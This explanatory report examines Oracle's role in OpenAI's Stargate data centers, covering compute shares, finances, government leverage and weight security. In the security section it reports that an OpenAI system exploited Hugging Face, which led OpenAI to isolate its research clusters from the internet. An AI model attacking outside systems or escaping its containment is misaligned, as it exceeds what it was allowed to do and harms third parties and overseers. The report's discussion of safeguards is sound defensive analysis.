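# Oracle's role in running OpenAI's data centers and what it means for compute governance

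## How much of OpenAI's computing does Oracle run, and who depends on whom?

Oracle is an American software company that also rents out computing power over the internet. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, owns very few of the chips it uses, and Oracle has become one of its main suppliers. Most of their joint work falls under Stargate, a $500 billion data center program that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced in January 2025 with White House backing. At the sites where Oracle is involved, other companies build the data centers, Oracle fills them with AI chips, and OpenAI rents the chips. One site, in Abilene, Texas, is already in use. In a statement dated November 20, 2026, Oracle described it as the campus "where Astra-6 was trained", apparently meaning OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model.

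The arrangement interests people who work on AI policy because of compute governance, which means overseeing AI by tracking, allocating or restricting access to the computing power ("compute") used to train and run models. The usual case for it comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024). (Five of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI.) The paper argues that four properties make compute easier to govern than the data and algorithms that also go into a model.

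Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in a large building that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable because whoever has the chips can keep others from using them, if only by unplugging the network or the power, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm once it is public. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML produces. When the paper came out, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center graphics chips, and a few large firms dominated cloud computing.

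Oracle is the last link in that chain before the user. Sastry and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to use AI chips must either possess them or, more commonly, rent them from a cloud company, and that whoever possesses the chips can generally exclude others. In principle, then, Oracle could cut off OpenAI's access to the chips it runs. How useful that is to a regulator depends on how much of OpenAI's computing Oracle runs and whether Oracle could afford to cut it off.

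### Who runs what at Abilene

Running OpenAI's data center at Abilene involves at least four jobs. Oracle does two of them, though people often say it "runs" or "operates" OpenAI's data centers.

The real estate side of the project owns the land and buildings and keeps the computer halls supplied with power and cooling. The infrastructure company Crusoe built the site, and Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists Lancium, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure as partners alongside it. Oracle owns the chips, installs the racks, replaces what fails and decides what stays switched on. It also provides the cloud service, meaning the networks, software and accounts through which a customer reaches the machines. OpenAI supplies the models and workloads, and decides whether a given block of chips is used to train a new model or to answer ChatGPT users.

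Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, describes Oracle as "the chip owner rather than the facility operator" in its running estimate, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The group's *AI Chip Owners* explains that it assigns ownership informally, without strict legal or financial criteria, and that outside investors may own part of some hardware or have a claim on it as collateral. For compute governance, legal title matters less than who can deny access. More than one company can probably do that at Abilene, since Oracle can close OpenAI's account and whoever runs the building could cut the power to Oracle's racks.

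### The sites

Abilene is one of Oracle's five Stargate sites. *Oracle AI Infrastructure in 2026 and Our Commitment to Local Communities* (Pitcock, 2026) lists the others as Shackelford County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Port Washington in Wisconsin and Saline Township in Michigan. Epoch AI's April survey, *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), included two more US sites, but SoftBank was to own the hardware there.

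Comparing them requires two units. IT power is the electricity the computers can draw, excluding cooling and other building loads. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, measured by peak 8-bit operations per second. The table's figures for the developers and for Michigan come from the April survey. The rest come from Epoch AI's newer *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* and *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*, except New Mexico's power, which comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

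| Site | Developer | Planned IT power | Planned H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | 824 MW | 1.02 million | In use; estimated complete November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 1,400 MW | 3.62 million | Under construction, to late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | 1,750 MW | 5.10 million | Under construction, to late 2028 |
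| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | 902 MW | 2.63 million | Under construction, to end of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | 1,400 MW including cooling and other loads | 2.9 million | Under construction, to late 2028 |

These are outside estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The Abilene figures are more certain than most, because Crusoe has given a figure of 103 MW per building and Oracle has confirmed deliveries. On September 10, 2026, Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW. Epoch AI puts the computing capacity of those six at 764,000 H100-equivalents. It extrapolated the completion date of the last two from the pace of the earlier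 ones, and almost three weeks after that date Oracle was still calling the campus "nearly complete". The figure of 1,019,000 H100-equivalents for November may therefore be slightly premature.

The schedule has slipped before. In a fact sheet, Oracle (2025) expected all eight Abilene buildings by the middle of 2026. Shackelford, however, may be moving faster than estimated. Epoch AI estimated from a state construction filing that the first building would start operating in August 2027, but Oracle said in November 2026 that it would hand over the first racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips within weeks. Filling a building and getting it working takes longer, but at Abilene the first full building came about three months after the first racks. The same gap at Shackelford would still put it well ahead of August.

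The plans for the five sites add up to about 15 million H100-equivalents, nearly nine times all the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Almost all of the planned capacity is still to be built, and plans on this scale do change.

### Oracle's share of OpenAI's compute

Calculating Oracle's share of OpenAI's computing requires an estimate of the total. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts those figures into chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. It estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave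 a similar figure of 1.64 million.

Abilene had two finished buildings at that date, with about 255,000 H100-equivalents and 206 MW. That was 15 percent of OpenAI's compute (12 percent if the total was at the top of the interval, 20 percent if it was at the bottom) and 11 percent of its power. The compute share is higher because Abilene's chips are newer than the rest of the fleet's and do more operations per watt.

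The 15 percent figure depends heavily on timing and on which machines are counted. Epoch AI dates the second building's full operation to December 24, 2025, one week before the end of the year. Without that building, Abilene's share falls to 7 percent. The total also probably leaves out the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks these could add up to roughly a quarter to OpenAI's fleet, which would lower Abilene's share to about 12 percent. However, the figure covers only Abilene, so Oracle's full share was higher if OpenAI was renting from other Oracle data centers at the time.

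Abilene has roughly quadrupled since then, but OpenAI's current total is not public, so Oracle's current share is unknown. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from September, still gives OpenAI's compute as of December 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If those are right, Abilene's 824 MW would be 14 to 16 percent of OpenAI's power, a few points more than the year before. Oracle's share through Abilene would reach a quarter only if OpenAI's total had stalled at around 3.3 gigawatts, which is unlikely given that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget.

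Epoch AI names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, as OpenAI's main computing suppliers in 2026. The claim that one provider runs much of OpenAI's computing therefore doesn't describe the whole fleet well.

If OpenAI trained Astra-6 at Abilene, as Oracle says, then Oracle's share of the compute that matters to a regulator might be close to 100 percent for that model, even if Oracle supplied only a small part of OpenAI's total. This is quite possible because a final training run uses a modest share of OpenAI's compute, small enough to fit at one site. According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to serving users, and in 2024 most of the research half went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI's latest ranking lists Abilene as the second-largest known AI data center in the world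 by compute, behind Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

But one clause in a press statement is weak evidence for this, especially since Oracle issued the statement to calm investors. The statement does not give the dates of the training run or the number of chips used, and "trained" could mean every stage of making the model or only the longest one. Until September 10 the site had at most about 509,000 H100-equivalents working, and OpenAI may not have used all of them on one job.

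### The money

The dependence looks very different in dollars. OpenAI has reportedly agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over five years. *Oracle-OpenAI $300B Deal Explained*, by the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2025, updated October 2026), says the contract covers 4.5 gigawatts and starts in 2027. It also puts Oracle's contract backlog, meaning signed business not yet delivered, at $664 billion on August 31, 2026. If the backlog includes the whole OpenAI contract, that contract makes up about 45 percent of it. OpenAI's true share could be lower if Oracle has booked only part of the contract, or higher if the backlog includes other OpenAI business.

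Spread evenly over five years, $300 billion is $60 billion a year. Oracle's cloud infrastructure business took in $7.4 billion in the quarter to August, or about $30 billion at a yearly rate, so OpenAI would be paying Oracle about twice what all of that division's customers pay now. The $60 billion is also more than OpenAI plans to spend on compute from all suppliers in 2026, so Oracle is relying on a customer that has to grow a good deal to pay it.

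Oracle has to buy the chips first. It spent $28.5 billion on capital projects in that same quarter, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, and its free cash flow was minus $5 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). In November it finished selling $20 billion of debt and shares. Oracle then announced that it had all the money it needed for its OpenAI contract, including some financing from vendors, and that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow before December 2027, when the second half of its fiscal year 2028 starts.

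Oracle rents the buildings. In a securities filing quoted by Oladimeji (2025), it disclosed $248 billion of further lease commitments, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of fifteen to nineteen years. Not all of these leases are for OpenAI, but where they are, Oracle has committed to at least fifteen years of rent for a customer with a five-year contract. Wisconsin's utility regulator seems to have had a similar worry about electricity. Its rules could require Oracle to post more than $7 billion in collateral for the Port Washington site, in case Oracle abandons a power supply built for it, according to *Oracle faces a $7bn bill to power its Wisconsin AI hub* (Stan, 2026). A company with a credit rating of A- or better would be exempt.

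Oracle also depends on the data center developers. In September 2026 it sent the developer of the New Mexico site a force majeure notice, invoking a contract clause that excuses a party from obligations it can't meet because of events outside its control. Oracle cited problems with the energy supply for the site, which is to run on gas-powered fuel cells. Wheatley reads the notice as a way to delay payments if the site misses its 2028 date, rather than an attempt to leave the deal, and Oracle insists that the site is on schedule. Oracle had also denied an earlier Bloomberg report, relayed in Capital Brief's *Oracle pushes back some OpenAI data centre projects to 2028*, that shortages of labor and materials had moved some OpenAI sites from 2027 to 2028. When a site is late, OpenAI goes without the compute and Oracle goes without the revenue.

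OpenAI is diversifying its sources of computing. It signed with Google as a cloud supplier in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. Plans for a 3.2-gigawatt campus in Georgia followed in July (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*). In November, a smaller cloud company, TensorWave, agreed to provide 457 MW of chips from Nvidia's rival AMD over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026).

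The biggest of these deals is OpenAI's 20-year lease on a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio, which SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own and operate (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts. The first 800 megawatts should arrive in 2028, and construction should run through 2032.

In April, the five Oracle sites made up more than four-fifths of Stargate's planned US capacity. Adding Ohio and Georgia lowers their share to a little over a third, assuming Oracle ends up owning no chips at either site. These are rough estimates, accurate to one digit at best, because the sources mix different measures of power. Most of the alternatives on that list, however, will still be under construction for the next two years.

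### Does having few providers help?

Concentrated computing arguably makes AI easier to regulate. Sastry and colleagues observe that a significant part of the compute behind leading AI models is in a fairly small number of data centers, which puts it within reach of regulation. A government that wants to know who is training which models can ask a handful of cloud companies instead of every developer. Those companies have their own records, so the government doesn't have to rely on what developers report, and they can cut off a developer's access to chips if it breaks the rules.

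Much of this holds up. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Abilene is detectable, since outside researchers have dated the completion of each building from satellite pictures and paperwork. Public estimates of OpenAI's total compute are weak, which is another reason to ask the providers. The best estimate for 2025 has an upper bound almost twice its lower bound and was possible only because OpenAI chose to publish its power use. There is no public estimate for 2026. Oracle, Microsoft and CoreWeave could each report how much computing they run for OpenAI from their own records.

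Each provider, including Oracle, could report only on its own machines, so a regulator would have to add another set of records each time OpenAI signed a new supplier. Monitoring a single provider makes sense when a training run stays with that provider, as the Astra-6 run may have done at Abilene, but it is a poor way to track OpenAI's computing as a whole.

The objection to this argument is that Oracle has little reason to report OpenAI to anyone, and less to cut it off. Sastry and colleagues describe a supply chain with few sellers, and Oracle's case adds a dominant buyer. OpenAI accounts for perhaps 45 percent of Oracle's backlog, and Oracle has negative cash flow and leases that outlast the contract. At $60 billion a year, a one-month suspension would cost Oracle about $5 billion in revenue, as much as the cash it burned in the August quarter.

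The figures support this reply more strongly on cutting OpenAI off than on reporting. Telling a regulator how many chips a customer uses costs almost nothing unless the customer takes offense and moves its next contract elsewhere, or the report leads to a suspension. OpenAI has shown that it will redirect its business. It dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts and sent that capacity to other locations, so Oracle has reason to fear upsetting it. A legal duty to report would change this, since OpenAI could hardly blame Oracle for obeying the law and would find it harder to punish Oracle if every rival provider had the same duty.

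Oracle would depend less on OpenAI if it could rent the chips to somebody else. When OpenAI gave up the Abilene expansion, Microsoft took the adjoining 900 MW site, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reports that by May 2026 the hourly price of an AI chip had risen about 30 percent that year, so a provider with idle chips would have found customers. Oracle's loss from a cutoff would then be the difference between OpenAI's price and the next customer's, plus the rent it misses during the months it takes to switch. Oracle might be able to bear that loss for the million H100-equivalents at Abilene. That seems less likely for the 15 million planned across five sites, because they equal about three-quarters of all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and very few companies could rent that much.

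## What part does the US government play in Stargate?

President Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025, alongside Oracle chairman Larry Ellison, Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. Nobody there promised public money, although the setting could suggest a government program. Stargate's $500 billion was to come from investors, starting with SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. According to the transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), Trump offered emergency declarations to speed up construction and said the companies could generate electricity at their own sites.

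All three executives gave Trump credit for the project. Ellison said it would be impossible without him, and Son said the partners wouldn't have gone ahead if Trump had lost the election. For Abilene this can't be right, since Ellison also told the room that ten buildings were already under construction there. (He expected 20. The campus has eight.)

The companies brought up national security themselves. In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), they promised "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". They didn't explain what the capability was or offer the government any rights over it.

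The US government's legal control over a data center would have to come from something more specific than a president's endorsement, such as a permit, a lease, a loan guarantee, a contract or an export license. The government has some of these in connection with Stargate, but few of them apply to the chips that Oracle runs for OpenAI.

### Permits, land and electricity

A week before the announcement, President Biden had signed an order that did tie help for data centers to security. Executive Order 14141, printed as the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy departments to look for federal land that they could lease for the largest AI data centers. The leases were to carry four kinds of security condition:

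- Companies would have to follow government-chosen standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).
- Whoever owned or operated the data center would sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help evaluate models developed, run or stored there.
- Companies would report who had invested in the site and in the models running on it, and would limit the role of any investor the departments objected to.
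- Companies would help assess the national-security implications of their models, and would commit where appropriate to offering them to the government for national-security work.

These terms would have come close to a full system of compute governance if they had applied to Oracle. The second term covered any model on the premises, no matter who had built it, so a company that only rented out chips would still have had to sign.

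At the Stargate event, a reporter asked Trump whether he would rescind the order. He said no, because he liked the idea of opening federal land to data centers. He revoked it six months later. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) gave as the reason that the order would have loaded projects with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The revocation also removed the order's security conditions, and the replacement, Executive Order 14318, contains no similar ones.

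*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the new order in the Federal Register, is mostly meant to speed up permitting. It covers data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, which all five Oracle sites do. It directs agencies to find or create exemptions from environmental review, publish permit schedules and open up federal and military land. Permits give the government some power, because a builder who needs one to fill a wetland can't start without it. But that power covers only the wetland and mostly ends once the data center is built.

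Biden's conditions would probably not have applied to Oracle's five sites anyway, since they covered only federal land and none of the sites is on it. They matter more for the campus OpenAI is leasing in Pike County, Ohio, where Oracle has no announced role. Part of that project is on Energy Department land at a former uranium enrichment plant. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its share was about 8 gigawatts and thanked the Trump administration for helping to redevelop the site.

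The government has the most bargaining power in Ohio. Japan is putting up $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired power there as part of a trade deal that lowered US tariffs, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). Citing Wall Street Journal reporting, Smith (2026) writes in *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* that the US government owns the electricity and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide which AI company would get it. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had all approached him about the site. An official choosing among four companies that badly want power could ask for a great deal in return, including the security terms in Biden's order, and nothing in the July order forbids this.

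There are two reasons to discount this leverage. The first 800 megawatts will come largely from the existing grid, and the first buildings may not be on federal land. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) found that the developer's permit filings pointed to a little over 1,000 acres of private land nearby. OpenAI describes the project as a mixture of private and federal land. If the early buildings are all on private parcels, the Energy Department won't be their landlord.

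### Oracle and OpenAI as government suppliers

Oracle sells a lot to the government. In December 2022 the Pentagon picked it, along with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, to compete for up to $9 billion of cloud work under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability program. Oracle also supplies the new health records system at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

These contracts come with security rules and audits, but the rules cover the systems that hold government data. Oracle keeps its government cloud separate from its commercial one, so an inspector would learn little about the data halls in Abilene from the government cloud's accreditation. The government could use the contracts to pressure Oracle on other matters, though so far the pressure has been about the contracts themselves. In September 2026, a House panel subpoenaed Oracle's leaders over the rapidly rising cost of the health records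 project. A committee interested in Stargate could try to subpoena them even if Oracle had no government contracts.

OpenAI also supplies the Pentagon, which in June 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for military and administrative uses. A year later, the company was preparing to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). As a customer, the Pentagon can set terms for the service it buys, but it gets no say over what else OpenAI trains, or where.

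The government can still punish a supplier. In early 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, a supply chain risk after it refused to drop limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The label was still in place in September, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Purchasing power can change how an AI company behaves, but in the best-known case the government used it to push for fewer restrictions on a model.

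### The argument over a federal backstop

A loan guarantee would have given the government a much stronger claim to look inside the sites, because a guarantor can ask for information and inspections before it backs a debt. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea at a Wall Street Journal event in November 2025, when she said that a government "backstop" could help finance AI chips, but she soon retracted the word. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

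That did not fully settle the matter, because a few months earlier the July order had told the Commerce Department to set up financial support for large data center projects, which "could include loans and loan guarantees". In October, OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI data centers. Federal loans already help fund the electricity supply. In February 2026, the Energy Department closed a $26.5 billion loan package for utilities in Georgia and Alabama, according to its *Powering America’s AI Future*. OpenAI plans a campus in Georgia, but the loans are meant to benefit the utilities' customers in general.

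In Ohio, Nvidia's guarantee covers the land, power and buildings, so taxpayers don't bear that risk. Nvidia, which sells the chips, is now the party that can set conditions in return for its guarantee.

### Oracle as a monitor: the TikTok case

Oracle already monitors security for TikTok under an arrangement with the US government. A 2024 law required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its US business or see it banned. At the Stargate announcement, Trump suggested that a buyer of TikTok could give the United States half of the company in exchange for a permit, and Ellison said it sounded like a good deal.

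Under the TikTok deal that closed in January 2026, ByteDance kept just under 20 percent of a new US joint venture, while Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX took 15 percent each. In its announcement, the venture calls Oracle its "trusted security partner". Oracle stores Americans' data in its cloud, continually reviews the app's source code, and checks whether the venture is keeping to national security terms agreed with the government. The venture retrains TikTok's recommendation algorithm on US data and secures it in Oracle's cloud.

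It is less clear who checks Oracle. Outside experts are supposed to audit the venture's cybersecurity program, but that isn't the same as auditing Oracle's reviews of the code. The government can enforce the terms but hasn't published them. Oracle also has an executive on the venture's board, and a strict finding would cost it money because it owns part of the venture and rents it computing.

With both TikTok and OpenAI, Oracle holds the machines and earns fees from the company it would be watching, though OpenAI's fees are far larger and harder to give up. But Oracle has an agreed right to read TikTok's code, backed by a law that can shut the app down. No public agreement gives it a comparable right over OpenAI's models, and a cloud customer would normally expect its provider to stay out of its work. Reading source code is also a more developed skill than judging a model. A reviewer can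 trace where a program sends user data, but can't read a model's weights in the same way to find out what it will do.

The TikTok case shows that the US government will accept a cloud company as a monitor, even one with a stake in the business it monitors. It is not known whether Oracle does this job well.

### Foreign money and the Abu Dhabi site

MGX is an investor in both Stargate and TikTok's new venture, and SoftBank, a lead partner in Stargate, is Japanese. Biden's order would have required companies on federal sites to disclose foreign investors and let the government limit those investors' role. The main remaining check is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that can block a foreign purchase or attach conditions to it. The committee reviews investments in existing US businesses, so a data center built from scratch is largely outside its authority.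 Because its reviews are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether it has examined MGX's part in Stargate.

Unlike Stargate's sites in the United States, its planned site in the United Arab Emirates can't get advanced Nvidia chips without a US export license. OpenAI and its partners announced the site, a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi called Stargate UAE, in May 2025. G42, an Emirati technology company, is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. If G42 doesn't meet them, the department can refuse the next shipment.

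Abilene has several times that number of chips, but they don't need an export license because they never leave the country. The government therefore has more legal control over a cluster in Abu Dhabi than over a bigger one in Texas, even though two of the same companies are involved in both.

### Does calling it national security help?

Some people welcome the national-security label because they expect it to bring protection and scrutiny. Biden's White House took this view. Its *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called building AI infrastructure at home a "national security imperative," and the order attached conditions. More recently, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety, welcomed the order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump signed in June 2026. He told NOTUS that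 it was an "immense shift" from a White House that had previously rejected safety concerns.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that talk of a race with China helps AI companies win public support and avoid regulation. On this view, the government ends up promoting and buying from the companies it ought to regulate.

At home, the record since January 2025 mostly supports the critics. The only security conditions written for data centers lasted six months and never bound anyone. The June 2026 order that pleased MacKenzie asks companies to show the government certain models early, but it is voluntary and, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, cannot be read as a licensing requirement. The White House had also cut the review period from 90 days to 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry, as quoted in Semafor's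 *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). When the White House unveiled another order and an industry accord in September, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

MacKenzie still has a point about attention. A White House that asks to see models before release has at least accepted that they could be dangerous, and it could later make the request compulsory. The label has also led to vetting where a foreign company was involved, as with TikTok and G42, but it hasn't led to public conditions for an American company running American chips in Texas.

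The charge of secrecy is harder to support. The government keeps TikTok's security terms and foreign-investment reviews confidential, but it does the same in other industries, and anyone with satellite images can follow construction at Abilene.

The government's conflict of interest is easier to see, especially in Ohio. In October 2026, Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, was in Cincinnati promoting the project (Steffen, 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*). His department controls some of the land. The US and Japanese governments will share the income from the power plant until Japan has recovered its investment, after which the US share will rise to 90 percent. A federal order to switch off OpenAI's machines there could therefore cost the Treasury money.

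The government's interest could become more direct. OpenAI might give it a 5 percent stake, according to a report covered in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). A stake that size would be too small to control the company, but it would give the government another reason to want OpenAI to grow.

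## How well are the sites protected against theft, attack and failure?

Since Trump revoked Biden's security conditions, protecting the Stargate sites has been mostly up to the companies that build, run and use them. They need to protect OpenAI's model weights, training methods and user data, as well as the sites' ability to keep running.

The weights matter most for public safety, because a thief who copies them can run the model without OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyberattack abilities. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

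### Who is responsible for what

Neither Oracle nor OpenAI has published the security terms of their Stargate contract. The closest public substitute is Oracle's general cloud documentation, under which Oracle alone handles physical security and shares responsibility for hardware and software with the customer. Customers look after their own data, user accounts, network rules and encryption keys. A contract as large as OpenAI's may well divide these duties differently.

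This would mean that OpenAI decides who may use the model weights while Oracle guards the machines that hold them. *OpenAI for Countries*, OpenAI's statement on its foreign sites, promises that no person or company will get access to its models without OpenAI's direct approval. It doesn't explain what the partners must do to ensure this.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced stronger weight protections and encryption for Astra and paused any work on the model that didn't yet meet the new rules. Astra already existed by then, so its weights must have spent some time under weaker protection.

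OpenAI is mainly responsible for protecting its training methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an outsider can pick up some of them from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Guards at data centers in Texas can't prevent that. By July 2025 OpenAI was restricting knowledge of each project to the people working on it, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

User data reaches Oracle's machines whenever OpenAI runs ChatGPT on them. Abilene's first two buildings were being used to train and run models by early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*. OpenAI would normally control the accounts and keys that protect the data, while Oracle would control the building and the machines.

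All three companies share the job of keeping a site running, and OpenAI can move some of its work elsewhere when a site fails.

OpenAI also has to keep its own models from breaking out. After one of its systems exploited Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It also rebuilt its research clusters so that one compromised program could not reach the internet by itself, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI doesn't mention Oracle in that account, although Oracle provides the network at Abilene.

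### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard for protecting model weights comes from RAND, a US research organization that interviewed 32 experts on security and AI (RAND, 2024). It listed 38 ways to steal a model, from bribery to armed break-ins, and defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the data center must provide |
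|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The normal protections of a cloud data center |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guards, entry for authorized people only, a visitor log |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, searches for intruders and hidden devices |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | More guards, a log of all access, no personal devices near the weights, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
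| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters, strict device inspections, a completely isolated network for stored weights |

OpenAI can demand the measures in the right-hand column, but Oracle and the developer have to carry out most of them. RAND warns that extra effort against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, so excellent software at OpenAI wouldn't compensate for a badly guarded data hall.

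The limit on outgoing data works because weights are large. The biggest models take up terabytes, and copying one terabyte over a link capped at one megabyte per second would take almost twelve days, which gives defenders time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such caps are effective and whether they would interfere with legitimate work.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. But its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that companies could use existing technology to build SL5 sites for running finished models. These sites would have limited connections and fixed software, so they would suit a government agency better than ChatGPT.

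Training sites are harder to protect. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Machines that handle the model weights would have to be in shielded enclosures built to standards the US government uses for rooms holding intelligence secrets. Nobody could be there alone, and visiting technicians would need an escort. The network would have no outside connections.

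Companies can't add such protections to a finished building at short notice. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warned that security "can't be bolted on later". That is a problem for Abilene, where construction began in 2024. Oracle's other four sites are due in late 2028 and their designs could in principle still change, but the companies have announced no plans to build them to this standard.

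Neither OpenAI nor Oracle has publicly claimed a RAND security level for any of the sites. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, for contributing, but this doesn't commit OpenAI to anything. Their list of contributors, which was still incomplete, includes nobody from Oracle. Abilene almost certainly falls short of SL5, since it wasn't designed as an isolated site. Outsiders can't tell whether it is closer to SL2 or SL4.

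It is also unclear how much that matters. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Oracle's security record

Oracle dealt with three serious security incidents in 2025. The first became public in March, when a hacker offered to sell about six million records said to come from Oracle Cloud's login servers. Oracle denied that anyone had breached Oracle Cloud. In April it told customers that a hacker had taken user names from two obsolete servers, which it said had never belonged to its current cloud service, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure. It said the passwords on those servers were encrypted or scrambled.

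Critics accused Oracle of playing with words, because it had also sold the older service under the Oracle Cloud name. On April 16 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the scope of the incident was unconfirmed. It advised organizations to reset passwords that might be affected and check their software for stored login details.

The second incident involved Oracle Health, the medical records business Oracle gained by buying Cerner. Someone used stolen customer credentials to get into old Cerner servers sometime after January 22, 2025, and copied patient data. Oracle discovered this around February 20 and notified the affected hospitals privately. The public learned of it from news reports in late March.

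In the third, attackers exploited a flaw in E-Business Suite, Oracle software that companies use for finance and personnel records and often run on their own machines. Executives began receiving extortion emails in late September. Oracle first pointed customers to fixes it had released in July, then issued an emergency patch on October 4 for a flaw those fixes had not covered. Google's investigators found signs that the attackers had been exploiting that flaw since August 9. Dozens of organizations lost data, including The Washington Post, where the thieves took personal details of almost 10,000 current and former staff and contractors.

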